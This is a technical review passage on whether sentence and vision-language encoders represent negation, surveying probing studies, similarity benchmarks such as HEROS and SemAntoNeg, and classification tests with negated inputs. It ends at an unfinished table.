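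In *Know-Thy-Not*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the argument about objectives for encoders that match captions to images. Take the caption "a cat without a dog". No matching photo contains a dog, so the average vector of the matching photos has no component in the "dog" direction. Giving the caption a dog component therefore does nothing to reduce the part of the loss that pulls the caption towards its matches. Because the caption's vector has a fixed length, a dog component would also leave less length for the directions that do reduce this loss, so the best value is zero. But a caption with a dog component of zero gives the same score to a cat photo with a dog as to one without. Excluding dogs would take a negative component. Kim and colleagues call the zero component "dilution" and the negative one "rejection".

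The theorem assumes that every concept has its own perpendicular direction and that no photo has a negative amount of any concept. It also covers only half of the loss. The other half pushes a caption away from photos that don't match, so a photo of a cat with a dog in the same batch would push the dog component of "a cat without a dog" below zero. Kim and colleagues reply that such training mostly produces a general offset for the word "without", because "without" appears in every negated caption while any particular object is rarely the excluded one. That offset is the constant δ that makes a linear classifier fail. The argument applies only partly to text encoders. A photo can match "without a dog" only by lacking a dog, whereas "I am not happy" can be paired with a sentence such as "I am disappointed", which gives its vector something to move towards.

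The third reason is a shortage of suitable training pairs. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large collection of images and captions from the web, contain a negation word. Captions describe what is in a picture, so negation words are probably much more common in ordinary text. Text encoders instead lack pairs that differ only in the negation. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, note that even a very large batch rarely contains both a caption and its negation. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), the widely used encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 was trained on a billion sentence pairs, while a version meant to handle negation was trained further on only 80,000 pairs from negation datasets.

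### Evidence that encoders register negation

A short δ could mean that the encoder has discarded the negation, or that it has kept it in a form that barely affects the similarity score. To tell these apart, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information.

Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, probed BERT and RoBERTa, each in two sizes. They took 40,000 sentences with exactly one "not" and 40,000 without, picked one other token at random from each sentence, and trained a classifier to decide from that token's vector alone whether the sentence contained "not". The classifiers were right 72% to 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The other tokens' vectors therefore carry information about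 "not", so pooling does not reduce its contribution to one token's share. Accuracy falls with distance from "not". At equal distance, it is slightly higher inside the scope of the negation than outside. This may reflect clause boundaries in general rather than negation scope, because a control experiment found that other words are also easier to detect from within their own clause.

The signal is much stronger in CLIP. Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 captions in varied wording, then trained a linear classifier to separate the originals from the negated versions using the final token's vector. In all three CLIP models they tested, accuracy reached at least 99% at the fourth layer of the text encoder. Later layers encoded the distinction less well, which suggests some of the information is lost before the final embedding. They then used the classifier's weights as a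 direction and shifted the internal vectors of negated search queries along it. On 900 simple queries, such as one for a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier, the share of top results that satisfied the whole query rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, according to the strongest of the three AI models that judged the images.

The 99% result is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears. A classifier that separates captions from their negations only has to detect a negation cue, and a simple search for words like "not" and "without" would do nearly as well. Representing what the cue negates is harder. The steering experiment is more informative because adding the direction changed which images ranked first. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found a similar causal effect in multilingual language models. Altering the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, a small model, during translation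 changed "We are unwilling to participate" to "We want to participate" and "rarely" to "often".

Bayiz, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of Communities against Low-Credibility Content in Social News Websites*, tested whether one fixed formula can turn the embedding of a sentence into that of its opposite. They needed this to represent Reddit comments that disagree with a post as negations of the post. Their formula is h(not S) = A h(S) + b, where h(S) is the embedding of sentence S, and the matrix A and vector b are learned from 9,000 examples. On held-out examples, the predicted embedding had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with the true one, compared with −0.12 for reversing the sign of the original embedding. The positions of opposites are evidently related in a regular way, though an encoder does not place them at opposite ends of the space.

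The result is weaker evidence about the word "not". The examples came from an NLI dataset, and each pair consisted of an entailment and a contradiction of the same premise. Reversing a vector's sign reverses its cosine similarity, so −0.12 implies that the two sentences had an average similarity of about 0.12 before the reversal. Minimal pairs with "not" are usually far more alike, so these sentences must have differed in much more than a negation. Several encoders use contradictions from NLI data as explicit non-matches, but these may teach relatively little about negation, because an encoder can separate such sentences by their content words.

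The closest measurement of δ comes from CLIP. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the embeddings of "X" and "not X" for many everyday objects. On average, the difference was 0.31 times as long as the embedding, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.95, as in the worked example above. The differences for two objects had an average cosine of 0.62, where unrelated directions would be close to 0, so "not" has a fairly consistent direction. That direction is also mostly right, since ranking photos by it alone put a photo without the object ahead of one with it 70% of the time.

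Negation has almost no influence on how CLIP ranks photos. With the query "a X", CLIP ranked photos that contain the object above those that don't 88% of the time. With "no X" the order should reverse, but photos without the object came first only 11% of the time, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. Adding the negation lowered the average score of photos with the object by 0.017 and raised that of photos without it by 0.008. This combined shift of 0.025 was too small to overcome the margin that the object's name creates.

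Alshehri and colleagues also isolated the part of each negated query's vector that points away from the plain query's vector, and multiplied it. This raised the success rate for negated queries from 12% to about 66%. Later work on fixes explores the related idea of re-weighting dimensions. In another test, they swapped these parts between objects, for example using the "dog" part in the query about a cat. The model's ability to rank photos correctly fell from 65% to 51%, which is chance level. The useful information is therefore specific to each object, and the part that all negations share contributes little to the ranking, as expected from the argument about linear heads.

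Some movements point the wrong way. For "neither A nor B", the corresponding part of the vector ranked photos correctly only 17% of the time, because it gave higher scores to photos in which the two objects were present. Making that part larger could only worsen the ranking. The success rate for this part of the vector also depended on the cue, at 65% with "not a X" and 53% with "no X".

Language models show the same gap between registering a negation and acting on it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six older open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of two possible next words. Adding the negation raised the right word's score relative to the other word's in 95% to 98% of cases, but the right word scored higher in only 45% to 58%. In two of the models, they found components that build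 a new representation for the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes words like "solid" and "liquid". Transformers can therefore produce a δ that depends on the negated word. Whether an encoder does so, and whether the information reaches its final vector, depends on its training.

### Whether one vector can represent both content and negation

Some researchers believe that no amount of training will solve the problem. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that no CLIP-type space, where images and texts are unit vectors compared by cosine similarity, can represent both basic content and negation correctly. *SpaceVLM* (2025) makes the same claim and adds that it holds however much data is used for fine-tuning. It models a negation as a subspace instead of a single point.

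The proof starts from conditions that Kang and colleagues think any good space should meet. Two of them matter most here:

- A text must be less similar to its own negation than any other text is. "A cat" must be further from "not a cat" than "a dog" is.
- Two negated texts must be more similar to each other than the same two texts without the negation, since "not a cat" and "not a dog" are both true of most things.

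The vector least similar to any given vector is its opposite. Kang and colleagues conclude that the first condition, together with the need to represent content, forces the vector for "not a cat" to be the negative of the vector for "a cat". But then the two minus signs cancel when "not a cat" is compared with "not a dog", so their similarity equals that of "a cat" and "a dog", which violates the second condition.

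The logic is sound if one accepts the conditions, but the first condition is much stronger than a classifier needs, and for many purposes it is undesirable. It would make "I am not happy with this phone" less similar to "I am happy with this phone" than to a recipe for soup. A classifier only needs each sentence to fall on the correct side of a boundary. Suppose that the first number in an embedding stands for the topic of phones and the second for sentiment. Let "happy" be (0.98, 0.2), "not happy" (0.98, −0.2), "bad" (0.95, −0.3) and "not bad" (0.995, 0.1), all with a length of about 1. The first number identifies all four as phone reviews, and the sign of the second gives each the right sentiment, although "happy" and "not happy" have a similarity of 0.92. Adding "not" lowers the second number for "happy" and raises it for "bad".

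Even in image search, a single vector can do better than the one CLIP produces for the query. Alshehri and colleagues handled "no X" by computing the probability p that a photo contains the object and ranking photos by 1 − p, which put the right photos first 88.7% of the time. Since 1 − p falls as the similarity to "X" rises, this gives the same order as searching with minus the vector of "X". For "a car but no traffic light", the vector of "car" minus some multiple of the vector of "traffic light" likewise has the negative component that Kim and colleagues say is necessary. Existing training doesn't produce such vectors. Alshehri and colleagues tested five versions of CLIP fine-tuned for negation or word order, and for "no X" these put photos without the object first only 9% to 19% of the time.

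One vector can express only a limited number of exclusions. Kim and colleagues calculate that if a vector of length 1 has to keep a negative component for every absent concept, each component shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of concepts. With 1,000 concepts, each is at most about 0.03. This would seriously constrain an encoder that had to support any label a user might think of, along with its negation. A sentiment classifier with two or three fixed labels needs only a few such directions, which fit easily in 768 dimensions.

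## Similarity tests on sentences and their negations

To test for negation insensitivity, researchers compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a sentence and its negation. This similarity is hard to interpret by itself because some encoders give fairly high similarities to any two sentences, so a useful test also measures similarity after other small edits for comparison. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) built a dataset with six kinds of edit and tested 60 encoders on it.

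### Six edits to one sentence

The HEROS dataset is built from 1,000 sentences of 9 to 24 words in GoEmotions, an emotion dataset of Reddit comments. In each sentence, Chiang and colleagues picked a verb or adjective that has both a synonym and an antonym, and made six altered copies of it. The table shows the edits on an invented sentence, "I think the battery is good".

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
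| Synonym | I think the battery is **fine** |
| Antonym | I think the battery is **bad** |
| Random word that fits the gap | I think the battery is **here** |
| Typo | I think the battery is **godo** |
| Negated main verb | I **do not** think the battery is good |
| Negated target word | I think the battery is **not** good |

The synonyms and antonyms were chosen by hand, which took 72 hours. Where the main verb was already negated, the "not" was deleted, so in some pairs the original sentence is negative and the altered one is affirmative.

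To make encoders comparable, they rescaled the similarities. For each encoder they computed the average similarity c̄ of 250,000 pairs of unrelated sentences and used it to adjust each raw similarity c:

normalised similarity = (c − c̄) / (1 − c̄)

After normalisation, unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones score 1. A raw similarity of 0.90 becomes 0.875 if unrelated sentences average 0.20, but only 0.50 if they average 0.80. All HEROS figures below are normalised.

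### The effect of training data

The clearest comparison in HEROS involves MPNet, a language model with 110 million parameters that several teams have turned into sentence encoders. The encoders in the next table all use this network and differ only in the sentence pairs they were trained on.

| Training pairs | Synonym | Antonym | Random word | Negated main verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.838 | 0.947 |
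| Paraphrases, including NLI data | 0.934 | 0.727 | 0.809 | 0.707 |
| All available pairs, one version | 0.922 | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.914 |
| All available pairs, another version | 0.923 | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

The synonym scores barely change from row to row, but the negation scores vary widely. In the encoder trained on questions and answers, negating the main verb lowers the similarity by 0.053, while substituting a random word lowers it by 0.162. In the paraphrase encoder, negation has the largest effect of the four edits.

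Chiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to which pairs count as matches in training. "The phone is waterproof" and "The phone is not waterproof" both answer the question "Is the phone waterproof?", so training an encoder on question-answer pairs can push the two sentences close together. The paraphrase collection includes NLI datasets, whose contradictions serve as explicit non-matches. The "all" encoders were also trained on NLI data, but it made up only 0.24% of their 1.17 billion pairs.

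This comparison is not controlled, because the training collections differ in more than their NLI data. SimCSE provides better evidence because it has versions trained with and without NLI data. For the BERT-based model, the similarity of a sentence and its negation is 0.915 without NLI data and 0.778 with it. For the largest model, based on RoBERTa, the figures are 0.936 and 0.705.

Encoder size affects the scores much less than training data does. GTR, a family of encoders trained on question-answer pairs and similar data, goes from 0.940 at 110 million parameters to 0.910 at 4.8 billion. Sentence-T5, which comes in the same sizes but was also trained on NLI data, goes from 0.741 to 0.662. The smallest Sentence-T5 separates sentences from their negations better than the largest GTR, which is over forty times its size.

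Very small networks are an exception. MiniLM-L3, a paraphrase encoder with three layers, scores 0.901 on negation and 0.894 on synonyms, so it places a sentence slightly closer to its negation than to a copy with a synonym. Chiang and colleagues suspect that it has too few parameters and too short an embedding. The 6-layer and 12-layer versions also produce 384 numbers but score 0.812 and 0.771, so the cause is probably depth rather than embedding length.

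Averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind of word embedding that doesn't depend on context, gives a similarity of 0.988 for negation and 0.861 for synonyms. This is the pure dilution that the pooling formula predicts when "not" cannot change its neighbours' vectors. Almost all the encoders gave a lower similarity when the negation fell on the main verb than when it fell on the chosen word, so their vectors partly reflect the negation's position in the sentence.

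Standard similarity benchmarks do not reveal these differences. A RoBERTa encoder trained on all available pairs and a smaller one trained on paraphrases average 81.07 and 81.12 on these benchmarks, but score 0.884 and 0.734 on negated main verbs.

### Choosing between opposites: SemAntoNeg

HEROS measures how far a negation moves a sentence, but not whether it moves the sentence towards the right meaning. SemAntoNeg, a test that Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, ran on 114 encoders, comes closer to this. Each item has an input sentence and three candidates, and the encoder passes if the candidate with the same meaning has the highest cosine similarity to the input. For the input "I'm guilty", the candidates are:

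- "I'm innocent"
- "I'm not guilty"
- "I'm not innocent"

The third is correct, but "I'm not guilty" shares more words with the input, so an encoder that mostly matches words will choose it even though it means the opposite.

The test has 788 groups of four such sentences. Each sentence serves once as the input, making 3,152 items, and random guessing would score 33.3%. Vahtola and colleagues built the groups from a corpus of film-subtitle paraphrases. They found sentences containing "not" and an adjective, looked up the adjective's antonym in a dictionary, and checked the results by hand.

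A little geometry shows what a high score means. Let g be the vector of "I'm guilty" and i that of "I'm innocent", and suppose that "not" adds the same δ to both. For vectors of length 1, the most similar candidate is also the nearest one. With "I'm guilty" as the input, "I'm not innocent" must be nearer than "I'm not guilty", which requires

‖i + δ − g‖ < ‖δ‖

With "I'm innocent" as the input, "I'm not guilty" must be nearer than "I'm not innocent", which requires

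‖g + δ − i‖ < ‖δ‖

The squares of the two left-hand sides add up to 2‖i − g‖² + 2‖δ‖², which is more than 2‖δ‖², so the two conditions cannot both hold. The two negated inputs lead to the same pair of conditions. An encoder that adds a constant δ can therefore get at most two of every four items right. If an encoder scores well above 50%, "not" must move different sentences in different directions. A linear classifier can label both "not happy" and "not bad" correctly only if "not" moves "happy" and "bad" in different directions.

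The best encoders in the test had trained on NLI data, and the fifteen fine-tuned for NLI scored between 66.6% and 93.6%. General-purpose encoders did much worse, and several scored far below chance because they systematically picked the sentence with the most words in common. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then the most downloaded encoder in the Sentence Transformers library, scored 1.9%. The MPNet encoders ranked in the same order as in HEROS, scoring 76.1% after paraphrase training, 31.9% after training on everything and 17.5% after question-answer training.

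Vahtola and colleagues point out weaknesses in SemAntoNeg. It covers only "not" with an adjective, and "good" appears in more than 270 of the inputs. Of the 105 items that all the best encoders got wrong, 70 involve the pair "possible" and "actual", which are hardly opposites in everyday speech, so some of these errors are faults of the test.

### The encoders used with SetFit

SetFit, the few-shot method described earlier, starts from an existing encoder that the user chooses. Hugging Face's *SetFit documentation* lists no default. Tunstall and colleagues used three encoders in their English experiments and a fourth for other languages, and both tests include all four.

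| Encoder | Use in the SetFit paper | HEROS, synonym | HEROS, negated main verb | SemAntoNeg accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | Main results | 0.934 | 0.707 | 76.1% |
| all-roberta-large-v1 | Large version | 0.928 | 0.884 | 35.4% |
| paraphrase-MiniLM-L3-v2 | Small version | 0.894 | 0.901 | 0.03% |
| paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2 | Other languages | 0.950 | 0.734 | 79.9% |

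SetFit's main encoder, MPNet, thus separates a sentence from its negation fairly well, but the encoders in the large and small versions do not. Yet on RAFT, a benchmark of eleven practical few-shot tasks, SetFit scored 71.3 with the large RoBERTa encoder and 66.9 with MPNet, so a user who relied on this benchmark would choose the encoder that does much worse on negation.

Hugging Face's quickstart guide suggests consulting the leaderboard of MTEB, a large benchmark for text embeddings. The guide's example uses bge-small-en-v1.5, one of the newer models that place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase.

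### Newer encoders

These newer models, often called universal text embeddings, are trained on very large and varied collections so that one encoder can serve many tasks. Cao (2025, *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*) tested eight of them, chosen for their high MTEB scores, and two older encoders from the "all" group in HEROS.

Cao started with STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A program wrote a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. Cao then compared the first sentence's similarity to its partner with its similarity to its negation. In one pair, people gave the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a rating of 0.96. Of the nine models shown for this pair, eight gave the first headline a higher similarity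 to its negation than to the second headline, and one gave the same figure for both. For example, bge-small-en-v1.5 gave 0.95 for the negation and 0.89 for the second headline.

Across the dataset, the outcome depends on how alike the two original sentences are:

- For pairs rated below 0.2, which have little or nothing in common, the negation was the closer sentence in 99.27% of cases. This is unsurprising, since the partner is usually about something else.
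- For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases.
- For pairs rated above 0.8, the paraphrase was closer in 77.25% of cases, so the encoders still ranked the opposite statement above a near-equivalent one more than a fifth of the time.

The average encoder thus scores a sentence and its negation as about as similar as a pair that people would rate between 0.6 and 0.8. The rating guidelines describe 0.6 as "roughly equivalent", with some important information missing or different.

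Cao also ran SemAntoNeg. The next table combines those results with the earlier ones.

| Encoder | Main training data | Accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| roberta-large-nli-mean-tokens | NLI | 93.6% | Vahtola and colleagues |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Mixed, built on a 7-billion-parameter language model | 81.78% | Cao |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | Paraphrases, including NLI | 76.1% | Vahtola and colleagues |
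| Best of the eight universal encoders | Mixed | 68.87% | Cao |
| Average of the eight universal encoders | Mixed | 58.64% | Cao |
| Average of the two older encoders | Mixed ("all") | 33.32% | Cao |

Cao concludes that universal embeddings understand complex negation much better than older encoders, which on average scored 33.33%, the same as guessing. That holds for the two older encoders in the comparison, but both come from the group that had very little NLI data. Fourteen of the fifteen encoders fine-tuned for NLI in the earlier test beat all eight universal encoders, and the best of them also beat the 7-billion-parameter model. Building on a large language model did not guarantee a good score, since two other encoders built this way scored 58.52% and 55.03%, no better than the average universal encoder.

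However, NLI training can make encoders worse at detecting paraphrases. Vahtola and colleagues note that a BERT encoder with 87.4% on SemAntoNeg reached only 75.9% on a standard paraphrase test, where specialised models exceed 90%.

Tests from 2026 are narrower but show the same tendency. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, and negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98. A single example proves little about an encoder, but one "not" is likely to have the least effect in a long sentence. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negated sentences with "fuzzed" ones, whose wording varies while the meaning should stay close to the original. A good encoder should place the negations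 further from the original. Some encoders did, while for others the two sets of similarities overlapped almost completely.

*The Sound of Absence* (2026) tests encoders that match text to audio recordings, including one with 7 billion parameters, and part of it compares texts only with other texts. For a negated query q, it calculates

[s(q, affirmative) − s(q, unrelated)] / [s(q, paraphrase) − s(q, unrelated)]

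where s is the similarity. The result would be well below 1 if the encoder placed the query nearer to a true paraphrase than to the affirmative text. It was 1.05 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on average for five versions of CLAP, an older model. The affirmative text was therefore slightly closer to the negated query than the paraphrase was.

The study also tested scope with variants of a query that negated different sounds. In the larger model, these variants had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.70 when one sound in the query was replaced by another, so changing which sound was absent altered the vector much less than naming a different sound. A classifier built on such an encoder would have trouble telling "great screen, no good battery" from "great battery, no good screen".

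### Related tests in medicine and with other edits

Negated findings are common in biomedical text, which makes the problem more serious there. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, trained six kinds of pre-transformer encoder on 1.7 million articles. The best agreed well with expert ratings of 100 sentence pairs (correlation 0.819). But it gave an average similarity of 0.652 to eleven pairs that the experts had rated highly similar, and 0.930 to thirteen pairs of a sentence and its negation. The other five models also gave the negated pairs the higher average, in some cases by less than 0.01. Blagec and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because there were so few pairs.

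In *ALIGN-SIM*, Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024) set out five properties that people would expect of a similarity measure and tested 13 encoders for them. Eight were language models that had not been trained as sentence encoders, and their embeddings were usually taken from the last layer. No encoder had all five properties. Most placed a sentence closer to a copy with one word replaced by its antonym than to a paraphrase.

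Another of the five tests pairs a negated sentence with an affirmative sentence of the same meaning, so their similarity should be high. Sentence-BERT scored highest, at 0.757, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 scored 0.260. This gap is hard to interpret because Mahajan and colleagues multiplied each similarity by one minus the encoder's average for random pairs. An encoder with a high average therefore cannot score high even on identical sentences. The OpenAI model scored 0.257 to 0.263 on most of the pairs that differ only in a synonym, so 0.260 is probably close to its maximum.

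In a follow-up study, *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) found that inserting a negation changed sentence vectors less than expected in every model tested, from SimCSE to Llama 3.

### From similarity to classification

These tests show that many encoders give a sentence and its negation nearly the same embedding. They do not measure how often a classifier built on those encoders mislabels text.

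A classifier's output depends on both how far negation moves a sentence's embedding and in which direction, as the margin calculation in the previous section showed. HEROS reports only the distance, averaged over 1,000 sentences. Its sentences come from an emotion dataset, but Chiang and colleagues did not assign emotion labels to the negated copies, so nobody can calculate an error rate from their results. They left open whether an encoder's HEROS scores are related to its performance on tasks such as classification.

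An encoder can give a sentence and its negation a low similarity without handling negation correctly. It could move every negated sentence a long way in one fixed direction and score very well on HEROS, yet a classifier built on it could label "not bad" as negative. An encoder that scores well above 50% on SemAntoNeg isn't relying on the simplest form of this shortcut, but the test still compares sentences with one another and not with labels.

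Encoders that do badly on these tests can still score well on ordinary classification. In the comparison by Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, a classifier trained on text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings correctly labelled 93.6% of film-review sentences as positive or negative. This was the best result among the 13 models, although text-embedding-ada-002, like the others, often failed the antonym test. In Hugging Face's example, SetFit with bge-small-en-v1.5 reaches 85.1% on SST-2 from only 16 labelled sentences. Neither score is evidence that the classifier handles negation, which decides the label in only about 11% of the SST-2 validation sentences.

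The consequences are more direct in systems that base decisions on the similarity score itself. A program that accepts any text whose similarity to a reference exceeds a threshold may accept a text that says the opposite of the reference. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) audits such thresholds in AI agents. A zero-shot classifier is less exposed because it compares scores for two or more labels, so the part of the score that comes from shared subject matter largely cancels out.

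### Whether a sentence and its negation should be similar

Some researchers reply that high similarity is not a defect. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" have the same subject and address the same question, and they are far closer to each other than either is to a sentence about tax law. Someone who searches for "Is this phone waterproof?" wants to find the review that answers no as much as the one that answers yes. Chiang and colleagues accept this argument for retrieval, so they gave HEROS no "correct" similarity scores, but they note that the same two sentences count as different in a paraphrase task.

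The human ratings in STS-B do not establish how similar a sentence and its negation should be. The rating guidelines define the levels by shared topic and details, from different topics at 0 to complete equivalence at 1, and do not mention contradiction. Cao considers this a limitation, because an encoder can match such ratings well while giving negation little weight. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) argues that the kind of similarity a model learns depends entirely on its training task, and that no model is best for every use. The MPNet results in HEROS are strong evidence for this, since the same network gave 0.947 or 0.707 depending on its training pairs.

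The reply justifies a high similarity between a sentence and its negation, but not a higher similarity than between two sentences with the same meaning. All the candidates in a SemAntoNeg item share a topic, so an encoder that measured only topic would score near chance. Scores of 1.9% and 17.5% mean that the encoders ranked candidates by wording. This matters more for sentiment and emotion labels than for topic labels, because the texts may all be about the same phone, and the classifier has to separate them by the opinion or emotion they express.

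One encoder can serve both purposes if vectors are compared differently for different tasks. Cao's remedy gives more weight to certain dimensions for negation tasks and leaves the embedding unchanged for other tasks. Some newer encoders accept a written instruction describing the task, so the same text can have one vector for search and another for judging sentiment. Cao tested four encoders of this type, and only two did better on SemAntoNeg than others of similar size, so an instruction does not reliably make an encoder more sensitive to negation.

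## Classification tests with negated inputs

A direct test is to give a classifier negated texts and count the wrong labels. The closest match to the zero-shot and few-shot designs described earlier comes from intent detection, in which a chatbot works out what a customer wants. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, tested sentence encoders on requests such as "I want to order a pizza" and refusals such as "I don't want to order pizza". Refusals often come up when a customer has to correct a chatbot that misunderstood them.

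### Requests and refusals

Zhang and colleagues took the test sentences from three standard intent datasets. For each intent, they wrote a few negated versions by hand, such as "no need to change user name", and had GPT-4 rewrite the original sentences to match. They needed the handwritten versions because adding a negation does not always change the intent. For example, GPT-4 turned "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta" into "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which is still a question about carry-on rules. GPT-4 also wrote implicatures, which imply an intent without stating it, such as "I am really hungry" for ordering food. Annotators checked 59 of the negated sentences and decided that nine (15%) still conveyed the original intent, so some of the errors below may come from faults in the test.

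The triplet task uses a request (such as "I want to order a pizza"), its refusal ("I don't want to order pizza") and a second request with the same intent ("I need pizza"). In the strict version, the encoder passes if the first request is closer to the second request than to the refusal. In the loose version, it passes if the second request is closer to the first request than to the refusal.

In the binary task, the encoder works as a zero-shot classifier with two labels, an intent and its negation. For example, given "please don't change my name", it chooses between "change user name" and "no need to change user name" by cosine similarity. The table gives success rates in percent.

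| Encoder | Strict triplets | Loose triplets | Requests labelled correctly | Refusals labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 (SetFit's main encoder) | 22.6 | 84.8 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| IAE, specialised for intents | 24.0 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 79.6 |
| instructor-base, which accepts a written instruction | 19.1 | 86.1 | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| instructor-large | 23.4 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 79.4 |

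The last row comes from the half of the data that Zhang and colleagues kept for final testing. Their table for the full data has 87.4 for refusals, but the two halves gave 79.4 and 78.9, so 87.4 is probably a misprint.

All four encoders failed more than three quarters of the strict triplets by placing a request closer to its own refusal than to another request for the same thing. When the second request was an implicature, they passed only 2% to 4%. Yet the same encoders gave about 80% of the refusals the right label. As the margin calculation implied, a high similarity between a sentence and its negation does not prevent correct classification. The two labels share nearly all their content, which cancels in p − n, leaving mostly the effect of "no need to".

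Accuracy was 10.7 points lower on negated inputs (refusals) than on requests for instructor-base, and 7.0 points lower for IAE. SetFit's encoder was 4.8 points more accurate on refusals (82.4%) than on requests (77.6%). These averages give only a range for how often an encoder labelled both members of a pair correctly. If each request is paired with one refusal, SetFit's encoder did so for between 60% (77.6 + 82.4 − 100) and 77.6% of pairs.

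The binary task is in one respect easier than sentiment classification. A classifier with the labels "positive" and "negative" must combine "not" with "happy", but one of the binary task's labels contains a negation, so an encoder can succeed by matching "don't" in the text to "no need to" in the label. Even so, instructor-large misclassified some plain refusals, including "please don't change my name, it was a mistake" and "i like this song, don't skip it".

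Most working chatbots have no negated labels. A classifier that must choose among 77 banking intents will probably assign "I don't want a new card" to the intent for ordering a card, since refusals in the strict triplets lie close to the requests they refuse. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues tested the classifiers they built with the full list of intents only on requests and implicatures.

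### Results after fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues then trained the encoders further. They took about 253,000 unlabelled sentences from dialogue datasets and had a language model write matches and non-matches for them. For example, a reason for no longer needing to know about icy roads served as a non-match for a question about icy roads. The results for instructor-large, again in percent, were:

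| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strict triplets | 23.4 | 51.1 |
| Loose triplets | 87.5 | 93.7 |
| Requests, two labels | 89.6 | 94.0 |
| Refusals, two labels | 79.4 | 83.1 |
| Requests, all intents, no examples | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Requests, all intents, ten examples each | 86.2 | 87.2 |

The strict triplet score more than doubled, but accuracy on refusals rose by only 3.7 points. A large improvement on a similarity test can therefore come with a small improvement in classification.

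Accuracy also depended on the choice of training sentences. With all seven kinds of generated sentence, accuracy on refusals in the development data rose from 78.9% to 90.7%, but accuracy on ordinary requests fell from 90.1% to 73.9%. The average of the two fell from 84.5% to 82.3%, so the encoder had mostly become more likely to choose the negated label. This was largely due to sentences about things the customer did not want, used as matches for an affirmative request, such as "i'd rather avoid forgetting to pick up charlie" for a reminder to pick up Charlie. Without these sentences, accuracy was 93.1% on requests and 83.3% on refusals. A test on refusals alone would therefore have favoured the version that mislabelled a quarter of ordinary requests.

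### Sentiment tests built from templates

The best-known negation tests for sentiment come from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. The tester writes a template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and a program fills the gaps to make hundreds of sentences, such as "I didn't love the food", whose labels are known. The failure rate is the share of sentences that the system mislabels.

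The tests covered the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in late 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2. The table gives failure rates in percent.

| Example | Accepted label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor. | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
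| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| This aircraft is not private. | neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

Either negation insensitivity or the negation shortcut could cause the failures on the first two rows. A classifier with the negation shortcut would pass the third row, so the near-total failure of the commercial services there points to negation insensitivity when other words stand between the cue and the adjective. The last row is an unfair test of BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained only on positive and negative examples.

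On the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, BERT scored 91.5% and RoBERTa 93.9%. These results are better than those in the table for two reasons. Many of the sentences would have the same label without the negation, and Ribeiro and colleagues printed the tests with high failure rates, so the table shows weak points rather than typical performance. Even so, Microsoft's sentiment team, which already had its own negation benchmark, found many previously unknown bugs in a five-hour session with CheckList.

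The commercial figures are seven years old and are a poor guide to the services sold today. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, later tested two fine-tuned models, a small DistilBERT (91.0% on SST-2) and a large RoBERTa (92.4%). They had Llama 2 generate 100,000 sentences, looked for patterns in those where Llama 2's labels differed most from the tested model's, and turned the patterns into templates. They report the percentage correct separately for negated negative words such as "awful" and negated positive words such as "nice".

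| Template | DistilBERT, "awful" | DistilBERT, "nice" | RoBERTa, "awful" | RoBERTa, "nice" |
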